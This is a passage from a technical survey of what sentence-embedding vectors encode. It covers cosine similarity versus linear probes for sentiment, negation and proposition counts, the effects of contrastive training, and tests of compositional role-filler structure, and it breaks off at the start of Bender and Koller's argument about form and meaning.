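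It would be too quick to conclude that cosines mean nothing. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, had shown that they can be arbitrary in certain linear models. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that this happens only when the training ignores cosines. If the training loss is itself computed from cosines, as in most modern encoders, stretching a coordinate changes the loss, so training settles how long each coordinate should be. (Normalising the vectors afterwards doesn't have this effect.)

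The reply is correct, but the cosine then measures only the kind of similarity defined by the training pairs, which may not be the kind a later user has in mind.

### Sentiment that a probe finds and cosine misses

Suppose a sentence vector has two coordinates. The first is ±1, depending on which of two topics the sentence is about, and the second is ±0.2, depending on whether its sentiment is positive or negative. A probe that checks the sign of the second coordinate always identifies the sentiment correctly. But two sentences with opposite sentiment on the same topic have a cosine of 0.96/1.04 = 0.92, while two with the same sentiment on different topics have a cosine of −0.92. Averaged over same-topic and different-topic pairs, the cosine is only 0.08 higher for sentences that share a sentiment than for those that don't.

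Real encoders resemble this example. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) tested eleven frozen encoders on sentences from film reviews. The table shows five of them. "Margin" is the mean cosine of same-sentiment pairs minus that of opposite-sentiment pairs. "Retrieval" measures how well ranking the other sentences by their cosine with a given sentence puts those that share its sentiment first. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 50.

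| Encoder | Year | Probe accuracy (%) | Margin | Retrieval | Retrieval after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 2021 | 77.4 | 0.015 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| E5-large | 2022 | 89.7 | 0.023 | 72.2 | 90.1 |
| Arctic-large | 2024 | 82.2 | 0.005 | 54.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 2025 | 91.3 | 0.029 | 64.3 | 90.3 |
| Harrier-0.6B | 2026 | 90.8 | 0.034 | 73.6 | 91.8 |

The direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounts for only 2.4% to 6.7% of the variance in the encoders for which Moghadasi gives a figure. In the two-coordinate example it is 3.8%. For the last column, Moghadasi left the encoder frozen and trained a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences to map its vectors to new ones in which sentences of the same sentiment are close together. Sentiment accounted for at least 85% of the variance in the new vectors, but the correlation between their general similarity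 scores and human ratings fell by 38 to 41 points.

In the full results across the eleven encoders, retrieval has a rank correlation of about 0.81 with probe accuracy and about 0.61 with the margin. These figures don't support Moghadasi's claim that retrieval follows the margin rather than the probe's accuracy. Margins are hard to compare between encoders because the cosines of some encoders all fall in a narrow range. The gap between probe and cosine is real, but the size of the margin exaggerates it for some encoders.

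Moghadasi suggests that the cause is training on pairs such as queries and documents, which match by topic. By that standard, "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" would be a good match. Switching one encoder, Jina-v5-small, from retrieval mode to classification mode alone raised its retrieval score from 63.2 to 73.8. The small network raised the score to 85.1 with the encoder still in retrieval mode. These results fit the explanation, but a test on one encoder can't establish it for the others.

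### Propositions in a sentence

In *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (November 2026), Li, Wu and Cui seem to locate two kinds of information in different places. They used PropSegmEnt, a corpus in which three annotators divided each Wikipedia sentence into propositions, its separate units of meaning. They asked whether a given proposition belongs to a given sentence, and how many propositions a sentence contains.

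For the first question, they gave 4,567 sentence-proposition pairs to an inference model that encodes both jointly. Just over half of the propositions belonged to the sentence they were paired with. The rest came from other sentences in the same article or from unrelated articles. The model was right 92.8% of the time and was weakest on definitions. For example, given a sentence about how "he" began acting in short films, it accepted "Timothée Chalamet is an actor", which is true in the context of the article but does not follow from the sentence alone.

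Li and colleagues then tried to answer the same question from separately computed vectors. The cosine between a sentence and a proposition was about 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the proposition belonged to the sentence. They also tried to rebuild each sentence's vector as a weighted sum of its propositions' vectors. This left 94% of the vector unexplained with MiniLM and 99.99% with a Qwen3 encoder. They conclude that membership can't be recovered linearly from current sentence vectors.

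The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. The geometric tests come from a pilot with 48 sentences, and none of them involved training a classifier on pairs of vectors. The comparison is between a model trained on a large amount of inference data and untrained formulas. A pair classifier of the kind SentEval uses might well be able to read membership from the vectors.

The pilot's figures are also inconsistent with each other. If a sentence has a cosine of 0.68 with even one of its propositions, that proposition alone leaves at most √(1 − 0.68²), or 73%, of the vector unexplained, and adding more propositions can only lower this. The 94% and 99.99% probably come from a different coordinate system, produced by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

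For the second question, Li and colleagues predicted the number of propositions with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They trained on 5,062 sentences and tested on 539. Because longer sentences contain more propositions, length alone could explain accurate predictions, so they also measured the correlation that remained after removing its effect. As a stricter check, they took 2,341 pairs of sentences with equal length but different numbers of propositions and counted how often the predictions put the two sentences in the right order.

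| Predictor | Correlation with the annotators' count | Correlation after removing length | Equal-length pairs in the right order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.83 | 0.49 | 69.8 |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.77 | 0.40 | 66.9 |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71.0 |
| Sentence length | 0.81 | −0.04 | – |
| Idea counter based on parts of speech | 0.66 | −0.18 | 41.6 |
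| Predicate counter | 0.57 | −0.06 | 48.3 |

Length alone beats two of the three probes in the first column, but the other columns show that only the probes detect anything beyond length. Two annotators' counts correlate at 0.735, so the probes agree with the reference about as well as people agree with each other. All three probes underestimate the counts for the longest tenth of the sentences, by 1.5 to 2.3 propositions on average. Even when sentences are equally long, the probes may be using other shortcuts, such as commas or the word "and".

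Li and colleagues first tried this with the pilot's 48 sentences, predicting each one from the other 47. They later retracted all of these regression results because they had fitted the whitening to the same sentences they were testing on. The results had looked plausible. The 2021 encoder did badly (0.14 after removing length, compared with 0.58 for a modern one), and whitening seemed essential.

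This can leak the answer. Whitening first shifts the vectors so that they sum to zero, which makes the held-out vector equal to minus the sum of the other 47. A regression with more coordinates than sentences can fit the counts for those 47 exactly, so its prediction for the held-out sentence is minus the sum of their counts. If the counts also sum to zero after centring, that prediction equals the held-out count.

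With the larger dataset, the 2021 encoder did as well as the modern ones. Whitening lowered the 4B encoder's length-adjusted correlation from 0.46 to 0.35. This drop qualifies the argument about coordinates. Whitening is invertible, so it would not have changed the predictions of an ordinary regression. It does change those of a penalised regression, because it magnifies directions with little variance, which the probe can then use without large weights. Most probes used in practice are penalised, so they also depend somewhat on the coordinates.

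### Negation in embedding models

Cosine handles negation especially badly. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98. But encoders differ. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) describes one that mostly places a negated sentence further from the original than a slightly altered sentence, and another that does the opposite.

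In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested ten encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Even when the raters considered two sentences nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the first closer to its negation than to the second in almost a quarter of cases. For pairs rated one step lower, this happened about half the time.

Such results could mean that the vectors lack the information or that cosine gives it too little weight. Cao separated these possibilities by reweighting the coordinates of frozen vectors:

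1. Take a text, a paraphrase and a negated version.
2. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. For each coordinate *k*, subtract its term in the cosine with the negated version from its term in the cosine with the paraphrase.
3. Average this difference over the training examples to get *v*ₖ, and rescale so that the largest *v*ₖ is 1.
4. Multiply coordinate *k* by a weight proportional to exp(*a* *v*ₖ), where *a* controls how strongly the weights differ.

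All the weights are positive, so this rescaling is invertible and can't add information. Cao tested it on a task where an encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Eight recent encoders averaged 59.2% with plain cosine and 73.7% with weights learned from only 200 examples, compared with 33% for guessing. So the vectors must have contained information that plain cosine didn't capture.

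When Cao learned the weights from simple negations instead, the average on the harder test improved by only 2.4 points. Most of the earlier gain therefore came from fitting the weights to the harder kind of problem, so it doesn't mean that there is a fixed set of coordinates for negation.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in CLIP, a pair of encoders that gives captions and images vectors in a shared space. CLIP ranks images by their dot product with the caption. Across many objects, pairs of captions such as "a dog" and "no dog" produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.94, when the rankings should have been opposite. For captions of the form "no X", an image without the object outranked an image with it only 11% of the time. Yet adding "not" moved the caption's vector in a fairly consistent direction, and ranking images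 along this direction alone was right 70% of the time.

Alshehri and colleagues then split each caption's vector into a part explained by the objects the caption mentions and a remainder. Magnifying the remainder raised accuracy on negation from 12% to 66%. It didn't help with "neither A nor B", because there the remainder by itself favoured the wrong images and was right only 17% of the time, so the weakness of the signal is not the only problem.

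*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports a negation direction in CLIP, found by training a linear classifier to tell captions from their negations. Such a classifier could succeed by detecting the word "not", so this is weaker evidence about meaning than Cao's harder test, for which detecting that word isn't enough.

### What training makes easy to read

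Contrastive training, the usual way to train sentence encoders, explains many of these results. Each training example has an anchor *A* and a matching text *P*, and the loss is

−log [exp(cos(*A*, *P*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(cos(*A*, *C*)/*τ*)],

where *C* runs over *P* and all the texts that don't match, and *τ* is a constant. The loss falls when *A* moves closer to *P* and away from the rest. Differences that often occur within matching pairs therefore shrink, while differences that set matching texts apart from the others grow.

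*Focus On Facts*, the recent study whose SNLI classifiers came up earlier, used this to train an encoder for factual equality. Each anchor had a matching rewrite, which stated the same facts in a different style and usually at much greater length, and a non-matching near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" instead of "magnesium". Before this training, the near-copy was closer to the anchor in 99.6% of the test cases. Afterwards, the rewrite was closer on average, but the near-copy was still closer in 70.6% of cases.

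Then came the test on SNLI. The classifiers used the features [*u*; *v*; |*u* − *v*|].

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, entailment | 0.523 | 0.889 |
| Mean cosine, neutral | 0.434 | 0.858 |
| Mean cosine, contradiction | 0.299 | 0.804 |
| Gap between entailment and contradiction | 0.224 | 0.085 |
| Logistic regression, three labels (%) | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| Logistic regression, without neutral pairs (%) | 87.5 | 70.4 |
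| Decision trees, three labels (%) | 67.0 | 52.2 |
| Decision trees, without neutral pairs (%) | 83.8 | 70.6 |

*Focus On Facts* explains the drop in terms of sets of facts. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis's facts are a subset of the premise's. The training rewarded equality of the two sets, so it penalised a hypothesis for leaving something out, as most entailed hypotheses do. (Cosine is symmetric, so it could not represent entailment fully in any case.)

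The smaller gap is weak evidence by itself, because the training pushed all the cosines into a narrower range. The classifiers' results are better evidence. Decision trees depend only on the order of the values in each feature, so rescaling the coordinates would not affect them, yet they lost nearly as much accuracy as logistic regression. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss concerns inference. Classifiers can also use cues in SNLI's hypotheses alone, and *Focus On Facts* doesn't control for this, so part of the loss may have occurred because the new encoder made those cues harder to find.

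Training can also make negation easier to read. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the encoder MPNet to place a sentence close to a hedged version ("I will probably go") and far from a negated one. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. One search test requires the encoder to rank two documents correctly for each of two queries that differ in negation. Guessing gets both queries right 25% of the time. MPNet scored only 8.1%, since an encoder that ignores the negation ranks the documents the same way for both queries and so gets one wrong. Fine-tuning raised the score to 40.6% but lowered scores on general benchmarks, from 43.7 to 36.9 for clustering and from 43.1 to 35.8 for retrieval.

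Fine-tuning doesn't always change what a probe can find. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), linear probes recovered features of style, such as word length and punctuation, equally well from several versions of an encoder, even though one version performed four times as well as another at its task. Pretraining had already made these features readable, so the versions probably differ in how they use them. *Polarity Classification with Multitask Learning Syntax Augmentation* (2026) reports that training for sentiment partly erased grammatical relations. Adding two contrastive losses raised the accuracy of identifying relations such as subject and negation by 24 to 91 points, to over 90%. Features that depend on the surface of the text may be harder to erase than features that depend on how its words are connected.

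Another response is to give each sentence more than one vector. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) describes an encoder that produces one vector for a sentence's explicit meaning and another for what it implies, so the sentence has two different sets of nearest neighbours.

### Features that many readers find

Some features arguably belong to the vector itself. If different probes find the same feature in vectors from different encoders, it seems odd to attribute that feature to any one task. Sentiment was readable in all eleven of Moghadasi's encoders, and the number of propositions was readable in all three that Li and colleagues tested. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes identified the subject, verb and object of simple sentences almost perfectly from three encoders, except for the object in ModernBERT.

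Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, provide stronger evidence because they compare different vectors from the same trained model. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, by the vector of the start marker and by the vector of a random word. In the transformer Electra, the average and the start-marker vector were almost perpendicular, but linear probes did about equally well with either on tests of grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, these two vectors were very close together, but on a test of whether words like "herself" have the right gender, probes scored 0.70 with the average and 0.34 with the start marker.

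Nastase and Merlo also trained a network to recognise a sentence's sequence of phrases from one kind of vector, and then gave it the other kinds. The network still worked with BERT and Electra, so the three kinds of vector encode this information in much the same way. Cosine similarity can easily fail to show such agreement. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine of 0.01, but a probe that uses only the third coordinate gives the same output for both.

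All three vectors come from the same layer of the same network, though, so we might expect them to share a coordinate system. Separate encoders don't, so researchers have to train a new probe for each one. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, looked for something more general. They learned a typical rotation that turns a sentence's vector into that of its negation, and tested it across seven languages in each of three embedding models. The predicted vectors had a mean cosine of 0.79 with the real ones. But the vectors of a sentence and its negation are already close. Their cosine was at least 0.6 in Cao's encoders, so predicting no change would already score well.

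The argument about coordinates supports this side of the debate, because linear separability doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. If a linear probe can separate positive from negative sentences in one coordinate system, it can do so in every other. Separability alone is easy to achieve, however, since a linear probe on Qwen3-Embedding-4B's 2,560 coordinates could fit almost any arbitrary labelling of that many sentences. Sentiment differs from such labellings because a probe trained on some sentences also works on new ones.

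Another, simpler explanation for the agreement between encoders is that they all process the same sentences, and a feature that is obvious from the words will appear in almost any reasonable encoding of them. In Moghadasi's study, a probe identified sentiment with 74.7% accuracy from averaged GloVe vectors, which use no sentence encoder, and with 77.4% accuracy from MiniLM vectors. Much of what the probes agree on may therefore be a fact about the sentences, as the argument from information would predict. The higher accuracy of stronger encoders, up to 91.3%, is better evidence that the encoders themselves contribute something.

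## Tests for compositional structure in sentence vectors

Sentiment, tense and the number of propositions are single facts about a sentence. Inference also depends on how the sentence's parts combine. For example, "cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats" contain the same words but imply different things. A sentence's meaning is compositional if it follows from the meanings of the parts and how they combine. Researchers have therefore tested whether sentence vectors keep the parts and their roles distinct, as a logical formula does.

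### Parts one can point to

Formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that translates sentences into logic, turns "cats chase mice" into something like chase(cats, mice), where the chaser comes first and the chased second. Position also matters for quantifiers. "Every dog barked" is true if the set of dogs is a subset of the set of things that barked, D ⊆ B. Since poodles are a subset of dogs, it follows that every poodle barked. A reader can check this inference in the formula, because D is to the left of ⊆, where replacing a set with one of its subsets always keeps a true statement true.

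Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing*, note that basic symbols stay recognisable inside the larger expressions built from them, whereas a vector spreads each symbol over many numbers. They distinguish two ways a vector can be interpretable. Each coordinate may have its own meaning, or a procedure may decode the whole vector into symbols even though the individual coordinates are obscure. Inspecting the numbers in a learned sentence vector can reveal only the first kind of interpretability.

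### Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand and Smolensky's reply

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against neural networks as models of thought. People who can understand "the cat chased the mouse" can also understand "the mouse chased the cat". Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that the mental representation of a sentence has constituents, in this case representations of the cat, the mouse and the chasing, and that mental processes operate on these parts. They argued that a network without constituents doesn't explain why the two abilities come together, and that a network with them is just one way of building a symbol system.

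Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 with a recipe for putting constituents into a vector. Each word is a filler with a vector *f*, and each position in the structure is a role with a vector *r*. The sentence vector is

*v* = Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ,

where *f* ⊗ *r*, the tensor product, is the table of every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*.

The verb is the same in both of our sentences, so the example needs only two words and two roles. Let cats = (1, 2), mice = (3, 1), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Written row by row, the tables add up as follows:

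- "cats chase mice": (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1);
- "mice chase cats": (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1).

The vectors differ, and one can recover who did the chasing. Averaging the two numbers in each row of the table gives the subject. For "cats chase mice" the result is ((4 − 2)/2, (3 + 1)/2) = (1, 2), which is cats. For "mice chase cats" it is (3, 1), which is mice. Half the difference of the two numbers in each row gives the object. Exact recovery of this kind is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

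The multiplication is essential because adding the role vectors to the word vectors would give both sentences the same sum, cats + mice + subject + object. A transformer's input does add a position vector to each word's vector, and Abzianidze and colleagues explain that the network would otherwise ignore word order. But its later layers still have to connect each word with its position before the results are averaged.

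Tensor products produce large sentence vectors. With word vectors of 300 numbers and 20 roles, the sentence vector has 6,000 numbers. Ferrone and Zanzotto describe a compressed alternative, the holographic representation, which is only as long as a word vector but recovers the fillers only approximately.

Someone who shares Fodor and Pylyshyn's view could object that the vector (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain "cats" and only lets us calculate it. Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the vector. If changing the recovered part changes the system's behaviour in the right way, the part has the effects that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted constituents to have.

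Discussions of this topic often run together three claims:

- **Sentence vectors have no constituent structure.** This is true of averaged word vectors, because sentences with different roles get the same vector.
- **The structure exists but is not transparent.** This is true of the example above, where no single number stands for the subject.
- **A system can behave compositionally without such structure in its sentence vectors.** Whatever reads the vectors may do the combining.

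A failed probe or an unreadable list of numbers does not show that a sentence vector lacks compositional structure, and correct answers do not show that it has such structure.

### The same step after "some" and "no"

Adding word vectors loses more than word order. Consider "some dog barks" and "no dog barks". If a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, replacing "dog" with "animal" changes both sentences by the same step,

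*d* = animal − dog.

"Some dog barks" entails "some animal barks", but "no animal barks" entails "no dog barks". The direction of entailment therefore depends on the quantifier as well as on the step from "dog" to "animal".

A pair classifier also receives the two sentence vectors, which contain "some" or "no". Even so, logistic regression fails with all four of the usual features. Let *a* be its weights on the premise *u* and *b* its weights on the hypothesis *v*. Swapping premise and hypothesis leaves |*u* − *v*| and *u* ∘ *v* unchanged, so for either quantifier

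*s*(dog, animal) − *s*(animal, dog) = (*b* − *a*)·*d*.

This must be positive for "some", because only the inference from dog to animal is valid, and negative for "no". But *d* is the same in both cases, so no set of weights classifies all four pairs correctly.

Role-filler products don't automatically solve this problem. If "some" and "no" are fillers with a role of their own, changing the noun from "dog" to "animal" still adds (animal − dog) ⊗ noun, whatever the quantifier. One solution is to make roles more specific, so that "noun after *no*" is a different role from "noun after *some*". The other is to leave the combining to the classifier. A network with a hidden layer can detect the quantifier in *u* and the direction of the change in *v* − *u*, and let the quantifier determine whether the effect of that direction is reversed. Its answers would be compositional even though the vectors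 are plain sums. That may be how added word vectors reached 93.9% in the quantifier experiment of Bowman, Potts and Manning.

Real encoders also produce fairly constant steps. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports that replacing one particular subject with another moves ModernBERT's sentence vectors in similar directions across sentences, with a mean cosine of 0.89. But all the sentences followed the pattern "the … will … the …", so this doesn't show whether the step changes after "no".

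### Comparisons with reordered words

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, built inference pairs in which word order decides the label. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z", such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". In each of three sets of 14,670 pairs, the entailed and contradictory hypotheses contain exactly the same words, so a classifier that ignores order can label at most half the pairs correctly. The researchers trained the classifiers on SNLI. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

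| Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | Averaged word vectors | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is more Y than Z | Z is more Y than X | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| Z is less Y than X | X is less Y than Z | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Z is not more Y than X | X is not more Y than Z | 49.0 | 45.2 |

The second row shows how misleading a weak baseline can be. InferSent beats averaged word vectors by 20 points, but it is still at the level that any order-blind classifier could reach. (Averaging scores below 50% because the classifier can also answer "neutral", which is never right here.)

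InferSent labelled nearly all the pairs in the first row as entailment and nearly all those in the second as contradiction. Dasgupta and colleagues traced this to SNLI. Of the 1,000 SNLI pairs with the greatest word overlap, only 8.5% are contradictions, so high overlap suggests that a pair is not a contradiction. Pairs containing antonyms are contradictions 61.2% of the time, and pairs containing a negation 58.4%. InferSent had learned these word-level cues and applied them where they don't work.

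The researchers then trained the same network from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs. It scored over 99% on new comparisons, and its SNLI accuracy stayed at 85%. The architecture could therefore learn the rule, but fitting the original training data had hardly required it.

*Analyzing machine-learned representations*, the group's follow-up, tested how general the learned rule was. The retrained network scored 82% on sentences with nouns absent from all the training data, and 83% when random vectors replaced the nouns. Without the comparison training, it had scored about 48% on both tests. So the network had learned something that did not depend on particular nouns.

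A further experiment found a limit. The researchers trained networks on two kinds of comparison, the "less" pairs and the pairs with identical words. A network that had never encountered a certain group of noun phrases scored 95.8% when they appeared in identical-word pairs. A network that had encountered them only in "less" pairs scored 67.7% on the same test. In the opposite arrangement, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 61.2%. The networks thus did worse on familiar phrases than on new ones. The phrases had come to indicate the kind of comparison, and the networks may have relied on them instead of on the words "more" and "less". If the networks had kept the rule separate from the phrases it applied to, earlier exposure to those phrases should not have lowered accuracy.

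These results all concern the encoder and classifier together. The vectors might still have encoded word order when the SNLI-trained classifier failed, and a separate probe can check whether they did.

### Who did what, and what was negated

In *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) trained probes on frozen sentence vectors. A program generated the sentences from a small vocabulary, using active and passive forms and relative clauses. "The professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor" describe the same event with the nouns in opposite order, so a noun's position doesn't reveal its role. All the nouns refer to people who could plausibly perform any of the actions.

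Ettinger and colleagues trained one probe to predict, from a noun, a verb and a sentence vector, whether the noun was the agent of the verb. Another received a verb and the vector of a sentence with two verbs and one negation, and had to predict whether that verb was negated. In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", "help" is negated and "sleep" is not. They inserted adverbs such as "actually" so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting "not" right before the verb.

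Each probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 examples and tested on 1,000. The test examples for roles used noun-verb combinations absent from training, and those for negation used adverbs absent from training. Averaged word vectors served as a control for cues in the words alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and guessing would give 50.

| Encoder | Are both words present? | Which comes first? | Who did it? | Is the verb negated? |
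|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| SkipThought, forwards | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| SkipThought, both directions | 79.4 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The control worked, which makes the word-order result more convincing than the earlier one from Adi and colleagues, in which averaged vectors reached 70%. InferSent's vectors contain word order, so its failure on comparisons does not prove that they lack it.

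The negation scores have a simpler explanation than compositional structure. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the encoders connect a negation with the next verb, however many adverbs intervene. In sentences of this kind, that rule gives the right answer without any representation of scope, the part of a sentence that a negation applies to. The weaker result for bidirectional SkipThought fits this explanation, since an encoder running backwards processes the verb before the negation. The forward part of the SkipThought vector is also smaller, because each direction supplies half. The test covers which verb is negated but not which nouns fall within the negation, and inferences from "no fruit" to "no raspberries" depend on the latter.

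No encoder did well on roles, where no simple rule was available. InferSent did no better than chance, despite its training on inference. But the probe may be partly responsible. It had to learn from 4,000 examples how each word shows up in the vectors. With InferSent, it was only 70.1% accurate even at detecting whether two words were in the sentence, which would make their roles hard to identify.

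### Rebuilding encoders from roles and fillers

A probe looks for one property at a time. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tried to reproduce a network's vectors entirely from roles and fillers:

1. Choose a scheme that assigns a role to each item, such as its position from the left.
2. Learn filler vectors, role vectors and a matrix *M* so that *M* applied to Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ comes as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
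3. If the network has a decoder, give it the approximations and count how often its output is still correct.

The first tests used recurrent networks that encode up to six digits as a vector and then decode it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the decoder still gave the right output when it received an approximation of that vector. Under "No positions", every digit has the same role, so the approximation is a bag of digits.

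| Task | From the left | From the right | Both | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the digits | 87 | 11 | 99 | 0 |
| Reverse them | 6 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Sort them | 90 | 90 | 92 | 89 |

In the repeating and reversing tasks, the approximation recovers structure, since the decoder can work from an explicit sum of role-filler products. In the sorting task, where the original order is irrelevant, a plain list of the digits works almost as well. The networks therefore kept structure mainly when the task required it.

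McCoy and colleagues then fitted the vectors of four sentence encoders. Two of them, InferSent and SkipThought, read a sentence word by word. The other two, a sentiment network and an inference network called SPINN, combine words along a tree. On a scale where fitting random vectors gives an error of 1, a bag of words had an error of 0.19 for InferSent, and the best role scheme lowered it only to 0.16. For SkipThought, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.42. The error fell more for the tree-based encoders, from 0.27 to 0.17 for the sentiment network and from 0.25 to 0.18 for SPINN. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the vectors amount to a bag of words plus some incomplete structure, though the encoders might also use roles that nobody had tried.

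Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, followed up on that possibility by having a network learn the roles. They first tested this method on a recurrent network that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions. The decoder was right 94.8% of the time with learned roles, compared with 44.0% with the best hand-made roles. They then subtracted the product for "opposite" from a command's vector and added the one for "around". The decoder usually produced the actions for the altered command, even after several such replacements. The constituents in this network therefore have the effects that the objection to Smolensky required, although they aren't visible in the vector's numbers.

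Learned roles helped less with the four sentence encoders. Compared with a bag of words, they reduced the error by 7% for InferSent, 21% for SPINN and 41% for the sentiment network, and increased it by 5% for SkipThought. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders. That seems fair for InferSent and SkipThought but too negative for SPINN and the sentiment network, which are tree-based.

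However, average error is an insensitive measure of structure. The SNLI premises in these tests differ mainly in their words and seldom only in who did what to whom. Even if an encoder reliably marked roles along a few directions, as Moghadasi's encoders did with sentiment, a bag of words would still fit most of the variation in its vectors.

### Splitting pooled vectors into components

More recent encoders usually average their word vectors, and Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, used this to break the sentence vector down. They first learned a dictionary of component vectors *d*ₖ, so that each word's vector is approximately a sum of a few of them:

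*x*ₜ ≈ Σₖ *z*ₜₖ*d*ₖ.

Here *z*ₜₖ is how strongly word *t* uses component *k*. While learning the dictionary, they also trained it to predict each word's part of speech and grammatical relation, which makes the components easier to interpret. Averaging over a sentence of *T* words gives

*s* ≈ Σₖ *z̄*ₖ*d*ₖ, where *z̄*ₖ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *z*ₜₖ.

They applied this to 20,000 English sentences and three encoders, and analysed pooling in MiniLM with 64 components. Some components are easy to name. One has adjectives such as "technical" and "major" among its top words, and 92% of its uses are for words that modify a noun. Another responds mostly to numbers, and another to grammatical subjects such as "they" and "wife". Nouns and verbs contribute most to the pooled vector, and punctuation contributes little.

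This yields a list of features, not a structure. Suppose there were components for "cat", "mouse", "subject" and "object". In "cats chase mice", "cats" would use "cat" and "subject", and "mice" would use "mouse" and "object". In "mice chase cats", the pairings are reversed, but the averages *z̄*ₖ are the same. They show that the sentence has a subject and mentions a cat, but not whether the cat is the subject.

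The loss may be in the description and not in the sentence vector. MiniLM computes each word's vector in context, so "cats" as subject and "cats" as object can differ in ways that 64 components miss. Whatever the components leave out of the word vectors also goes into the average. Tehenan and colleagues show which kinds of word dominate a pooled vector, while leaving it open whether the vector records who did what. (The attempt to rebuild sentence vectors from their propositions, described earlier, also looked for a weighted sum of parts without roles.)

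### Structure or a longer list

A list of features can distinguish the two sentences about cats and mice if it has an entry for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Recovering roles from a vector therefore does not show that the vector has constituents. In a constituent structure, "cats" contributes the same thing in both positions, so the vector for a new combination should be predictable from its parts.

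McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this prediction by fitting role-filler products to the internal vectors of language models. They left some combinations out of the fitting, for example every sentence with "scientist" as the subject. The fitted formula still worked on the omitted sentences, which a separate entry for each combination could not explain. They also edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the vectors have structure that is not transparent. However, a language model uses these vectors in further computation, and encoders that produce one vector for search may keep less structure.

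For such encoders, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* offers more limited support. Role-filler products explained over 90% of the variance in the vectors of three current embedding models, but that could mostly reflect which words occur, as it did with InferSent. The success of linear probes, mentioned earlier, is stronger evidence, because the same 77 occupations filled both roles and a bag of words can't show which one is the subject. However, every sentence followed a single template, with the subject always the second word, so the probes may have detected word position rather than grammatical role. Testing them on passives and relative clauses, as Ettinger and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

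## Arguments about meaning in models trained on text

A pair classifier might predict entailment accurately from two sentence vectors under every control described so far. Whether those vectors capture what the sentences mean would still depend on what meaning is, and philosophers disagree about that. Their recent debate is mostly about language models, but it also applies to sentence encoders, because most encoders are built on language models or word vectors.

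### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They call the observable side of language its form, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language. People speak with a communicative intent, such as getting someone to open a window, and the meaning relation pairs expressions with the intents they can serve. Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts. This too must connect to the world, for example by providing a way to test a sentence for truth.
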